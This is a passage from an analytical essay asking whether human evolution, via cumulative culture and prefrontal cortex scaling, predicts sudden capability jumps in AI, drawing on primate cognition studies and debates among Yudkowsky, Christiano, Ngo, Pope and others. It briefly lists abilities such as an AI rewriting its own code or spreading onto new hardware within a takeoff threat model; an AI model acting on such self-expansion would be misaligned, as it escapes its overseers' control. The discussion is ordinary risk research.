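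Yudkowsky and Soares now base the argument on a threshold. They think small improvements to hominin brains had a large effect, much as adding a little more of the same uranium to a pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They do not claim to know why, but their candidates include communication, abstract thought, and a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. An AI system might need to be only three or four times larger to cross a similar threshold, or it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. They add that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

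A threshold with an unknown cause is weak support for any particular forecast, because the forecast depends heavily on the cause. If the cause was a change in the design of individual brains, an AI system might cross another threshold by becoming slightly more capable. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues instead that individual brains improved continuously and that the jump came when culture allowed knowledge to accumulate between generations.

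## The argument that culture made the human step a one-off

On this view, humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because they began to learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up, and a species can make that change only once. Forecasters who accept this view think the human case is poor evidence of what AI developers would gain from larger or better-designed systems.

Stout and Hecht (2017) describe cumulative culture as knowledge and beliefs that have built up over generations until no individual could recreate them in a lifetime. Other animals have traditions too. Primatologists argued for decades over whether apes have culture, but *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that the field now largely accepts that they do. Researchers still disagree about whether any other animal's culture accumulates, but nobody thinks another species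 accumulates nearly as much as humans do.

### Testing apes and children

The best-known evidence comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in two African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 in an Indonesian care centre. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

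| Tasks | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) | Orangutans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them. In their view, children use these skills to learn what their group knows, and this learning produces most of the other mental differences between adult humans and apes.

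The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks depends heavily on a single trial. Children did better on three of the four tasks about causes and tools. The fourth task had only one trial, in which 23 per cent of children used a stick to pull in a reward, against 74 per cent of chimpanzees. Without that trial, the physical averages would be about 73 per cent for children and 67 for chimpanzees. The social gap also depends heavily on three trials in which the subject had to copy a solution. Leaving them out would cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

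The ages make the result harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children two and a half, so the study cannot show how well adult humans raised without human culture would reason about objects. But a child of two and a half already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. If size alone improved reasoning about objects, we might expect the children to have clearly outperformed the chimpanzees.

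Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to many more species, including bonobos, gibbons, lemurs and parrots, according to a 2020 review, *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos did about as well as the other apes, but so did the 18 macaques and baboons tested by Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and the birds in a 2020 study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A raven's brain is a tiny fraction of the size of an ape's. Either brain size matters very little for these abilities, or the battery is too coarse to detect real differences. If it is too coarse, equal physical scores for toddlers and chimpanzees don't show that the two reason equally well.

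Critics also dispute whether the social tasks were fair to the apes, because a human experimenter ran all of them. Herrmann and colleagues reply that apes in earlier studies did no better on such tasks when their partner was another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) reviewed nine prominent comparisons of apes and children, including this one, and found that none had matched the two groups on testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment or procedure. The children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. In one of the nine studies, children did better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, but the two apes that had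 been raised by people did about as well as the children.

Small details of procedure can also affect the results. Another of the nine studies found that about half of the one-year-olds pointed at toys they could not reach, while every ape walked as close as it could to the food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and other colleagues put food about as far away as the children's toys had been, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were. Apes had also repeatedly failed tests of whether they understand that someone else holds a false belief, but they passed in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), where they had to help a person and got a reward whatever they did.

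These criticisms probably mean the true social gap is smaller than 74 to 36. They weaken the claim that the gap is innate, but not the broader case for culture. If apes that grow up with people become better at social tasks, learning from others is improving their minds too. Kalan and Tennie report that contact with humans generally helps captive apes learn and solve problems, and they warn against treating the scores of deprived or traumatized apes as the upper limit for their species.

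Social learning may also be hard to separate from individual intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Among zoo animals kept in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems alone. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also improves learning by oneself. If that happened in humans, culture would have improved individual brains as well as adding to what people knew.

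### Lost explorers and lost tools

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case from human history in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers followed only part of the preparation and grew weaker even though they ate their fill. Burke and Wills died, and John King, the only survivor of their party, lived with the Yandruwandha until rescuers came.

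Stories like this are good evidence that a clever adult cannot quickly reinvent what a community took generations to learn. A chimpanzee left in the same desert would presumably have died sooner, so these stories are much weaker evidence about how humans compare with apes.

Groups can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in the far north-west of Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again. Tasmanians, cut off from Australia by rising seas more than 10,000 years ago, gradually stopped making bone tools and fishing gear. Some anthropologists think they just had less use for these tools, so the Greenland case is clearer evidence of lost knowledge.

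Henrich built a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and now and then someone does better than the model. The expected change in the best person's skill from one generation to the next is then

change = −α + β(ln N + 0.577).

With α = 7 and β = 1, a group of 300 loses 0.7 units of skill per generation, a group of 1,000 gains 0.5, and the break-even size is about 616 people. A modest change in group size, or in how well people copy, can therefore turn slow decline into steady growth without any sudden change in the individuals. Above the break-even size, returns diminish because each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 units to the gain per generation.

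Culture could then have made larger brains more worthwhile, as Shulman also argues. If a slightly larger brain lets a child learn 10 per cent more of what its elders know, the child gains one extra skill when they know ten useful skills and ten extra when they know a hundred. The larger brain needs the same extra food in both cases. Henrich therefore sees the large human brain as partly a result of culture.

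### A change in what evolution selected

In a 2018 blog post, Christiano bases his version of the argument on natural selection. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food, mating and competing with other chimpanzees. It gains almost nothing from a talent for science, and very little from passing on what it knows. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but selection did not favor those changes until culture began to help individuals reproduce. The abilities behind technology could then improve very quickly, because there had been so little selection for them before.

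Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly because developers have selected for it from the start. His argument is about sudden jumps and leaves open how far AI can go or how soon. Ngo (2020) points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even Christiano's smooth takeoff would be much faster than most people expect.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a lack of selection is the whole explanation. He gave a 45 per cent chance that it is the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. He put 40 per cent on culture being of little use to a species until its other mental skills are close to human level, and 15 per cent on cultural skills being too complex for such a species to evolve.

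The 40 per cent possibility is awkward for Christiano, because it means that the value of culture would have risen abruptly whatever evolution was selecting for. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copies lasts 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average from 10 attempts to 20, and 99 per cent accuracy would raise it to 100. A small, steady improvement in brains could therefore rapidly increase how much a group retains. The effect on culture as a whole might be more gradual, though, since easy skills would start to survive long before hard ones did.

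Ngo also asks whether developers will make oversights of their own, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that they will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more useful. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book on early neural networks in 1969, much of the field dismissed the approach, which later worked extremely well. An idea found late can also have a larger effect if computing power has grown in the meantime. And developers cannot always train for what they want. If they train systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, usefulness is partly a by-product of that training, as culture was of evolution.

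A commenter on Ngo's post replied that what developers select for matters more than how skilfully they select, because even clumsy developers would notice and keep a system that was somewhat more useful than the last one. That seems right for abilities that are useful in weak forms, such as writing code with some mistakes, but much less so for an ability that is worth almost nothing until it is nearly complete. Ngo suggested imagining a breeder who selects monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization, and asked whether the monkeys would get there more smoothly than humans did. Christiano's argument requires that they would. Ngo leaned slightly the other way, and nobody has evidence that would settle the question.

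### A new channel between generations

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives a more mechanical explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. What it passes to the next generation is mainly its genes, which change slowly. Humans got around this by teaching their children.

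Pope estimates that culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survived them. In this estimate, a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection, which acts on many genes across an entire population. The two are hardly comparable, so the estimate is very rough. But culture has clearly been far faster than genes, and Pope's argument would hold even with a large error in the estimate.

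Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large model that learns from text people have already written, rather than training billions of small systems and throwing away what each has learned. Each new model does start from scratch, but this wastes little. If each model takes ten times the computation of the one before, reusing all the earlier models' training perfectly would save only about 11 per cent of the computation needed for the newest.

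Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or look for new data that would teach them useful skills. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to study, because developers can experiment with early versions of both.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope is too confident about the history. Animals pass a good deal to their young outside their genes. Parents teach and set examples, beavers leave dams, and mothers affect their offspring through hormones. Monkeys have many "mirror neurons", which fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. If such channels were common and useful, it would be odd for evolution to have missed an enormous gain from improving them.

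The chimpanzees in Herrmann's study copied a demonstrated solution only 10 per cent of the time, so mirror neurons are not strong evidence that the gain had already been made. Kulveit's other objection is better. Once culture existed, people evolved in response to it for thousands of generations, so children's skill at learning from adults may be a result of the change rather than its cause. Similarly, a chihuahua's gentleness is a result of domestication and doesn't explain how wolves first became dogs.

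Kulveit suggests that culture may have done more than let people pass on more information. Ideas spread, vary and compete, so culture could be a second evolutionary process that runs across many brains at once and produced the use of fire, language and trade. A particular trick might have started it, rather than a gradual increase in capacity. In that case AI developers might find a similar trick, and Pope's reason for dismissing the precedent would fail. Kulveit also suspects that AI systems still waste knowledge they could pass on. GPT-4, for example, could not carry a new idea that a user had explained from one conversation to the next. Pope is right that AI systems inherit what people have written down, but in 2023 they were poor at passing on what they learned in use.

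### Knowledge outside the single brain

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the main human innovation was the ability to share and accumulate know-how, and that an AI would likewise depend on a vast stock of detailed knowledge. He thought no single project could easily build that stock, so he expected AI to improve across the whole economy, with many groups borrowing from one another.

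Hanson's view of history fits this argument. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he listed four great accelerations: the first animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The last two are good evidence that culture matters, because human brains did not grow during either.

Hanson still expected another acceleration in growth, after which the economy might double every week to month, as people copied human-like minds onto computers in huge numbers. Yudkowsky answered that better minds would matter far more than extra ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do one human's intellectual work. His point about chimpanzees is fair, but they cannot divide up a problem in words as humans can. A large group of humans might therefore keep up with a somewhat smarter mind much better than a crowd of chimpanzees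 could keep up with a human.

The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He wrote that most of what people call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, a single brain can do little to improve itself, and a gifted person raised without civilization would achieve very little. Civilization does improve itself, but only gradually. Chollet argued that scientific progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists and their funding grew exponentially, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

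If Chollet is right about where intelligence lies, AI has an easier start than human ancestors had. A developer doesn't need to rebuild civilization's knowledge, because so much of it is already in text that a model can learn from. The claim about science is a stronger reason to expect further gains to be hard, but it describes what happens when people add more researchers of roughly the same ability. Nobody has yet seen how much faster science would go with much more able researchers.

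### Whether more thresholds lie ahead

Yudkowsky himself set out the one-off argument in 2013. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and humans share knowledge. If those two facts explain most of the progress from hunting with spears to landing on the Moon, then larger brains and better algorithms explain little of it. That progress would be a one-off because a species can only begin to accumulate knowledge once.

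He answers that "we could be more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it." People pass on skills slowly, through speech, writing and years of practice. AI systems might transfer a complete skill at once, or make thousands of copies of a mind as good as Einstein's, which could share their thoughts directly.

He then raises the objection that going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit, so that perfect sharing would add comparatively little. The two simple models above differ on this. In Henrich's model, gains from a larger population shrink once a group is past the break-even point. In the copying chain, most of the benefit comes as accuracy nears 100 per cent. Raising accuracy from 0 to 1 per cent barely lengthens the chain, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes it ten times as long. Yudkowsky points to the printing press, which improved sharing long after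 speech and writing and came before the Industrial Revolution. The case is suggestive, but the press preceded the Industrial Revolution by several centuries, and many other things changed in between.

Generality may also have been a one-off gain. Perhaps any mind that can reason abstractly can in principle understand anything, in which case humans have already reached the limit. This argument is based on an analogy with computers, since any machine that can carry out a few basic operations can simulate every other computer, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a person could spend eternity simulating a brilliant mathematician with pencil and paper and still not understand the mathematics. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so the human level can hardly be the limit.

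He also lists abilities that humans lack and an AI might have, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting its own code and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. These abilities make it implausible that every important threshold is in the past. They don't show that crossing the next one would bring gains as large as culture did. Human history can't show this either, because it includes only the thresholds that humans have crossed.

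### Why the credit cannot be divided

The debate often turns to how much of the human advantage came from brains and how much from culture. Experiments with apes raised among people suggest that this question may have no answer. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around researchers, did far better and could follow unfamiliar spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child. But the child goes on to learn grammar, arithmetic and perhaps physics, which no ape has done. Human culture does little for a brain that cannot absorb it, and Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would, in turn, develop few distinctively human skills.

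When two causes depend on each other like this, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose achievement equals brain quality multiplied by culture. A chimpanzee has 1 for each and achieves 1. A human has 10 for brain quality and 100 for culture, and achieves 1,000. If we count the brain first, it adds 9 and culture adds the other 990. If we count culture first, it adds 99 and the brain adds the other 900. Both calculations are correct, but the brain's share of the total gain is about 1 per cent in the first and 90 per cent in the second.

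A developer instead needs to know how much a better mind would add, given the culture that exists now. In the same example, doubling the quality of the brain adds 1 unit of achievement when culture is worth 1, and 1,000 units when brain and culture are both at the human level. If the two multiply, the growth of culture would make further improvements in intelligence more valuable than they were for any ancestor. The example assumes that each doubling in brain quality remains equally useful, and it leaves out how hard a doubling is to achieve. But it shows that someone can credit culture with nearly all of humanity's past gains and still expect large gains from better minds.

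## Whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than size predicts

Competent groups have measured the prefrontal cortex and still disagree about whether it is unusually large in humans. If it had grown more than the rest of the brain, that would be simple evidence for the reorganization account. Penn and colleagues expect the human difference to lie there, and Yudkowsky cited a claim that the region had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. The idea is attractive because the region plays a role in self-control and planning. *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023) describes patients with severe damage to it who grasp a doctor's hands even though the doctor has asked them not to, and who explain that they can't help it.

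Both sides of the debate agree that the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in other primates studied. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, by Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), measured grey matter, the tissue that holds neurons' cell bodies, in brain scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The prefrontal cortex made up 21 per cent of the cortex's grey matter in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 13 per cent in macaques. In a reply, *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery call the larger human share "uncontroversial" but object that a share is often a misleading measure.

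Because of allometry, the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the cortex in larger primate brains. With a scaling exponent of 1.2, tripling the rest of the cortex multiplies the prefrontal cortex by about 3.7. That alone would raise the share from the chimpanzee's 17 per cent to 20 per cent, close to the human figure. The dispute is therefore about whether the human prefrontal cortex is well above the size predicted by the trend in other primates.

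In Donahue's scans, the human prefrontal cortex is 4.5 times the volume of the chimpanzee's, and the rest of the human cortex is 3.7 times the volume of the chimpanzee's. The prefrontal cortex therefore expanded about 1.2 times as much as the rest of the cortex, well below the factor of two that Yudkowsky cited.

### Where the border runs

Nothing on the brain's surface marks exactly where the prefrontal cortex begins. Anatomists often define it by the fourth of the cortex's six layers, which has many small cells in most of the region but not in the motor areas behind it. Levy points out that this definition leaves out some areas on the underside and inner face of the frontal lobe that researchers usually count as prefrontal. Another definition uses inputs from one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This includes the missing areas, but the same part of the thalamus also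 sends fibres to the temporal and parietal lobes.

A cruder method counts as prefrontal all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Donahue and colleagues tried this border on their scans, as well as a narrow border that follows the cell layers and a wide one that adds neighbouring areas involved more in thought than in movement. They had too little evidence about function to draw the wide border in chimpanzees.

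| Border | Human (% of cortical grey matter) | Chimpanzee (%) | Macaque (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the corpus callosum | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Narrow | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Wide | 26 | – | 14 |

Researchers who find a special enlargement object that the callosum border is biased against humans, whose prefrontal cortex extends further back. Donahue's volumes suggest that this bias is small under the narrow definition, because the border captures 74 per cent of the narrow region in humans, 80 per cent in chimpanzees and 76 per cent in macaques. The bias appears larger under the wide definition, where the border captures 59 per cent of the region in humans and 70 per cent in macaques.

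The choice of border affects neuron counts even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a study that found 34 per cent of the cortex's neurons in the frontal lobe. Of those frontal neurons, 85 per cent were in the prefrontal cortex, or 29 per cent of all cortical neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group estimates about 8 per cent. The higher figure includes areas that plan movements, which most anatomists exclude from the prefrontal cortex, and the lower one is based on the callosum border.

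### Neurons, volume and white matter

The figure of 8 per cent comes from a 2016 study by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who used the isotropic fractionator to count cells in the brains of a human, a baboon, a capuchin, a marmoset, an owl monkey, a galago and two species of macaque. Neuroscience News reports that the prefrontal share of neurons was about 8 per cent in all of these species. Gabi and colleagues concluded that the human region stands out only for its absolute number of neurons. Eight per cent of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex is about 1.3 billion, while a chimpanzee with the same share would have about half a billion.

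Donahue and colleagues report that, in Gabi's own data, the prefrontal region held 10 per cent of the human brain's cortical grey matter, against an average of 7.6 per cent in the two macaques. Its share of neurons was 8 per cent in the human and 7.35 per cent in the macaques. The human share is therefore about a third higher by volume but only 9 per cent higher by neuron count, because human prefrontal neurons are less densely packed.

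Donahue and colleagues think the extra volume matters. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and apes have more elaborately branched dendrites than neurons in early visual areas, so some of the added volume in humans may hold more synapses. Counting neurons would not reveal that change, and measuring volume would reveal the added space but not whether it holds synapses or something else.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 8 per cent figure. Gabi's group examined one hemisphere from one brain of each species. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, an earlier study, puts the human share at 7.6 per cent and notes that comparable frontal areas in the mouse also have about 8 per cent of the cortex's neurons. It suggests that mammals as different as rodents and primates may divide their cortical neurons in the same way. But if mice and humans have the same share,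 the measure may be too crude to reveal much about planning or reasoning.

The most striking difference is in white matter. Using the callosum border, Donahue and colleagues found that the prefrontal region had 12 per cent of the white matter in humans, 7 per cent in chimpanzees and 5 per cent in macaques. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same ratio of white to grey matter overall, 0.87 and 0.89. In the prefrontal region the ratio is 0.68 in humans and 0.46 in chimpanzees, so the difference there does not come from a general increase in white matter. The scans cannot show whether the human region receives more fibres from elsewhere, has more connections within itself, or has thicker or more branched fibres.

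Gabi's group, however, found only 5.5 per cent of human white matter in the prefrontal region, less than half of Donahue's figure, although both groups nominally used the same border. An unusual brain is unlikely to explain the difference, because Donahue's 60 people varied far too little. The two groups probably divided the tissue differently, and until somebody works out how, the white-matter result is promising but uncertain.

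### The choice of yardstick

The strongest claim of a special enlargement comes from Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*. They analysed the region's volume in 19 species and its surface area in 13, taking the surface areas from measurements that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published in 1909. In both datasets, great apes and humans had more prefrontal cortex than the trend in other primates predicts.

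The clarity of the result depends on what the prefrontal cortex is compared with. When Smaers and colleagues compared its grey matter with the rest of the cortex in the 19 species, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Brodmann's data gave a much clearer result (p = 0.007). Smaers and colleagues think the 19-species set is biased against finding an enlargement, because its method underestimates the size of the prefrontal cortex in great apes and humans.

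They prefer to compare the prefrontal cortex with areas that supply it with information or carry out its decisions, such as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Donahue and colleagues make the related point that the rest of the cortex includes association areas, which combine information from several senses and also grew a great deal, so comparing the prefrontal cortex with all the rest can hide its growth.

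Donahue and colleagues studied only three species, too few to fit a reliable line for nonhuman primates, but their averages allow a rough comparison of yardsticks. The predicted human values in the table come from extending a line through the macaque and the chimpanzee, using the narrow border for grey matter and the callosum border for white matter.

| Prefrontal tissue | Yardstick | Predicted for humans (cm³) | Measured (cm³) | Difference |
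|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | Rest of the cortex's grey matter | 121 | 105 | −14% |
| Grey matter | Primary visual cortex | 82 | 105 | +28% |
| Grey matter | Primary motor cortex | 32 | 105 | +233% |
| White matter | Rest of the white matter | 40 | 52 | +32% |

The human prefrontal cortex, at 105 cubic centimetres, can look slightly small or enormous depending on what it is compared with. The comparison with motor cortex is the least trustworthy, since the macaque's motor cortex is oddly small, perhaps because the animal has a small body and little muscle.

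When compared with visual cortex, the human prefrontal cortex looks disproportionately large mostly because visual cortex grew less than the rest of the cortex. Human primary visual cortex is less than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, while the cortex as a whole is nearly four times as large, so almost any region that kept pace with the cortex will seem too large. The same calculation puts all the cortex outside the prefrontal region 36 per cent above its predicted size, a larger excess than the prefrontal cortex has.

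Smaers and colleagues could answer that they care about how much prefrontal cortex an animal has per unit of visual input, and humans do have more. That may well matter for thought, but it doesn't mean that the prefrontal cortex grew more than the rest of the cortex would predict. Their comparison with other association areas is better evidence that it did, because those areas also grew quickly. They report that the prefrontal cortex outgrew those areas in the human line.

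A line through two species is a weak basis for prediction, so a second set of brains provides a useful check. In *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025) measured ten humans, ten chimpanzees and ten Japanese macaques. They interpret their results as a significant enlargement, but they compared shares of brain volume and did not fit a scaling line. The same rough calculation with their volumes gives a human frontal cortex, excluding its motor strip, about 5 per cent larger than predicted from the rest of the cortex. With Donahue's figures, the prefrontal cortex is 14 per cent smaller than predicted. Neither result suggests a large departure from the prediction in grey matter.

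### Which species set the line

Other researchers have fitted regression lines, and their results also depend on the choice of species. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analysed five data sets with methods that account for shared ancestry. They found that the human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. The relative size of the frontal cortex had not changed unusually fast on the human branch of the evolutionary tree, and it had changed significantly faster on some other branches.

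Smaers and colleagues reply that such studies fit one line to all primates without checking whether apes and humans belong on a higher line of their own. The criticism is fair, but the two patterns are hard to tell apart. For example, a monkey might have 10 units of other cortex and 1 unit of prefrontal cortex, and an ape 100 and 15.8. One rule with an exponent of 1.2 fits both animals exactly, which would make the ape an ordinary large primate. A rule with an exponent of 1 predicts only 10 units of prefrontal cortex in the ape, but it fits just as well if a single jump of 58 per cent occurred somewhere in the ape's ancestry. In that case, an anatomist would call the ape's brain reorganized.

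Smaers and colleagues tested both kinds of model and found that separate lines for humans, great apes and other primates fitted the data better. The ideal way to distinguish a steep line from a jump would be to compare monkeys and great apes with brains of the same size, but no living monkey has a brain as large as a great ape's. The result therefore depends on how well the trend among smaller brains holds for larger ones. Gabi's study is of little help here because it included no great apes.

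Even if Smaers and colleagues are right about a jump, much of it may have come too early to explain what separates humans from chimpanzees. They date the main increase relative to visual cortex to between 19 and 15 million years ago, in the common ancestor of the great apes and humans, so chimpanzees inherited it too. The later increase relative to other association areas is more relevant, and they place it in the six million years or so since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. CARTA's *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, a research summary, argues for a much more recent date, within the last 200,000 years. Skulls from that period already held brains about as large as ours, so an enlargement that late would be hard to attribute to overall brain growth.

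### Growth outside the prefrontal cortex

Some of the older disagreement comes from conflating the prefrontal cortex with the frontal lobe. In 2002 Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found that the frontal lobe takes up a similar fraction of the cortex in humans and great apes. But the lobe also includes motor areas, and Donahue's scans show that these take up a smaller share in humans, while the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger one. Primary motor cortex makes up 6 per cent of the cortex's grey matter in chimpanzees and 2 per cent in humans. Adding it to the prefrontal cortex gives 23 per cent in both species. According to CARTA's summary, association cortex also expanded within the other lobes while each lobe's overall share stayed much the same, although the effect was stronger in the prefrontal cortex.

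Expansion maps show this growth across the whole cortex. Wei, de Lange and colleagues (2019) matched the cortical surfaces of 29 chimpanzees to those of 30 people in *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks*. They report fourfold expansion in a lower frontal area and 3.8-fold expansion in a middle frontal area, compared with only 1.2- to 1.4-fold in the strips that control movement and register touch. But an area in the right parietal lobe expanded 3.7-fold, nearly as much as the frontal areas, and parts of the temporal lobe expanded about threefold.

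These multiples are uncertain. Amano and colleagues point out that Wei's group used a human atlas to divide up the chimpanzee brain, so the areas may not correspond. In Amano's measurements, the region for movement and touch is 3.3 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, close to the ratio for the whole brain. Donahue's figure for primary motor cortex alone is 1.4. Some of this gap must come from the groups counting different areas as motor cortex.

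The maps conflict within the frontal lobe too. Vickery, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution*, compared average human and chimpanzee brains and found the greatest expansion in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In Amano's volumes, this region makes up a smaller share of the human brain (2.3 per cent) than of the chimpanzee brain (2.8 per cent). One likely reason is that Amano and colleagues counted the front of a neighbouring fold as part of the orbitofrontal region in chimpanzees, which made the region larger.

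The maps are more consistent for association cortex in general. Amano and colleagues found that the whole brain is 3.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, but the middle part of the temporal lobe is 5.7 times as large, and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet is 4.9 times as large. This second area helps people work out what others think and feel, which is called mentalizing. Two other areas involved in mentalizing, the tip of the temporal lobe and the anterior cingulate cortex, had also expanded. Amano and colleagues suggest that this growth improved human social abilities.

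That is plausible, but it assumes that a larger area has more neurons and connections and so can do more. Barton and Venditti found that neurons became less dense as the frontal regions grew, so volume is a poor guide to neuron number. Comparing two living species also cannot show whether the temporal and parietal areas departed from a scaling rule or followed a steep one. The maps do count against the idea that evolution enlarged the prefrontal cortex alone. Barton and Venditti likewise recommend looking for the basis of human thought in networks spread across the brain.

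The evidence so far favours the scaled-up account for grey matter: the human prefrontal cortex has about as much as expected in a primate cortex as large as ours. The true volume could still differ moderately from the prediction, because the predictions are imprecise. If the true exponent were 0.1 higher or lower, the predicted size of the human region would change by about 14 per cent, enough to turn a small deficit into a small excess. White matter is the most likely to differ from the prediction, if Donahue's figures are more accurate than Gabi's.

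To settle this, researchers would need to define the prefrontal border by the same cell-structure criteria in many brains from all the great apes, gibbons and the larger monkeys, then measure neurons, synapses and white matter in the same tissue. They would fit the scaling line without humans and see how far above it humans fall. Chimpanzees and gorillas are the most important species to add because nobody has yet published prefrontal neuron counts for either that are comparable to Gabi's.

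## Whether more neurons make a species more intelligent

The case for easy gains also depends on more of the same tissue making an animal more intelligent, which anatomy alone cannot test. The obvious way to check is to compare species, because brain size varies far more between species than between people.

### Brain size and test scores

In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled results from many laboratory tests on primates, such as how quickly an animal learns a new rule or finds hidden food. Some primates did better than others across a wide range of tests, so the researchers could give each group one score for general ability. A year later they checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted those scores. Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked, reported that the best predictors were the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex. Measures that corrected for body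 size, including EQ, did much worse.

Body size may still matter. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner says that the study had too few species to settle the matter and that some correction is probably needed, since part of any brain is used to run the body. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction from primate species in which males are much larger than females. If the two sexes are equally able, the extra brain in the larger sex is what a larger body requires. The resulting exponent is about 0.27, far below Jerison's 0.67. With the lower exponent, an animal eight times as heavy as another would need a brain 1.75 times as large to be equally able, whereas Jerison's formula implies four times. The lower exponent also fits primates' test results better than EQ does.

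Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 36 species, including primates and other animals. In one, the experimenter repeatedly hid food in the same container, then moved it to another while the animal watched, and the animal had to avoid searching the first container. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted success much better than brain volume corrected for body mass.

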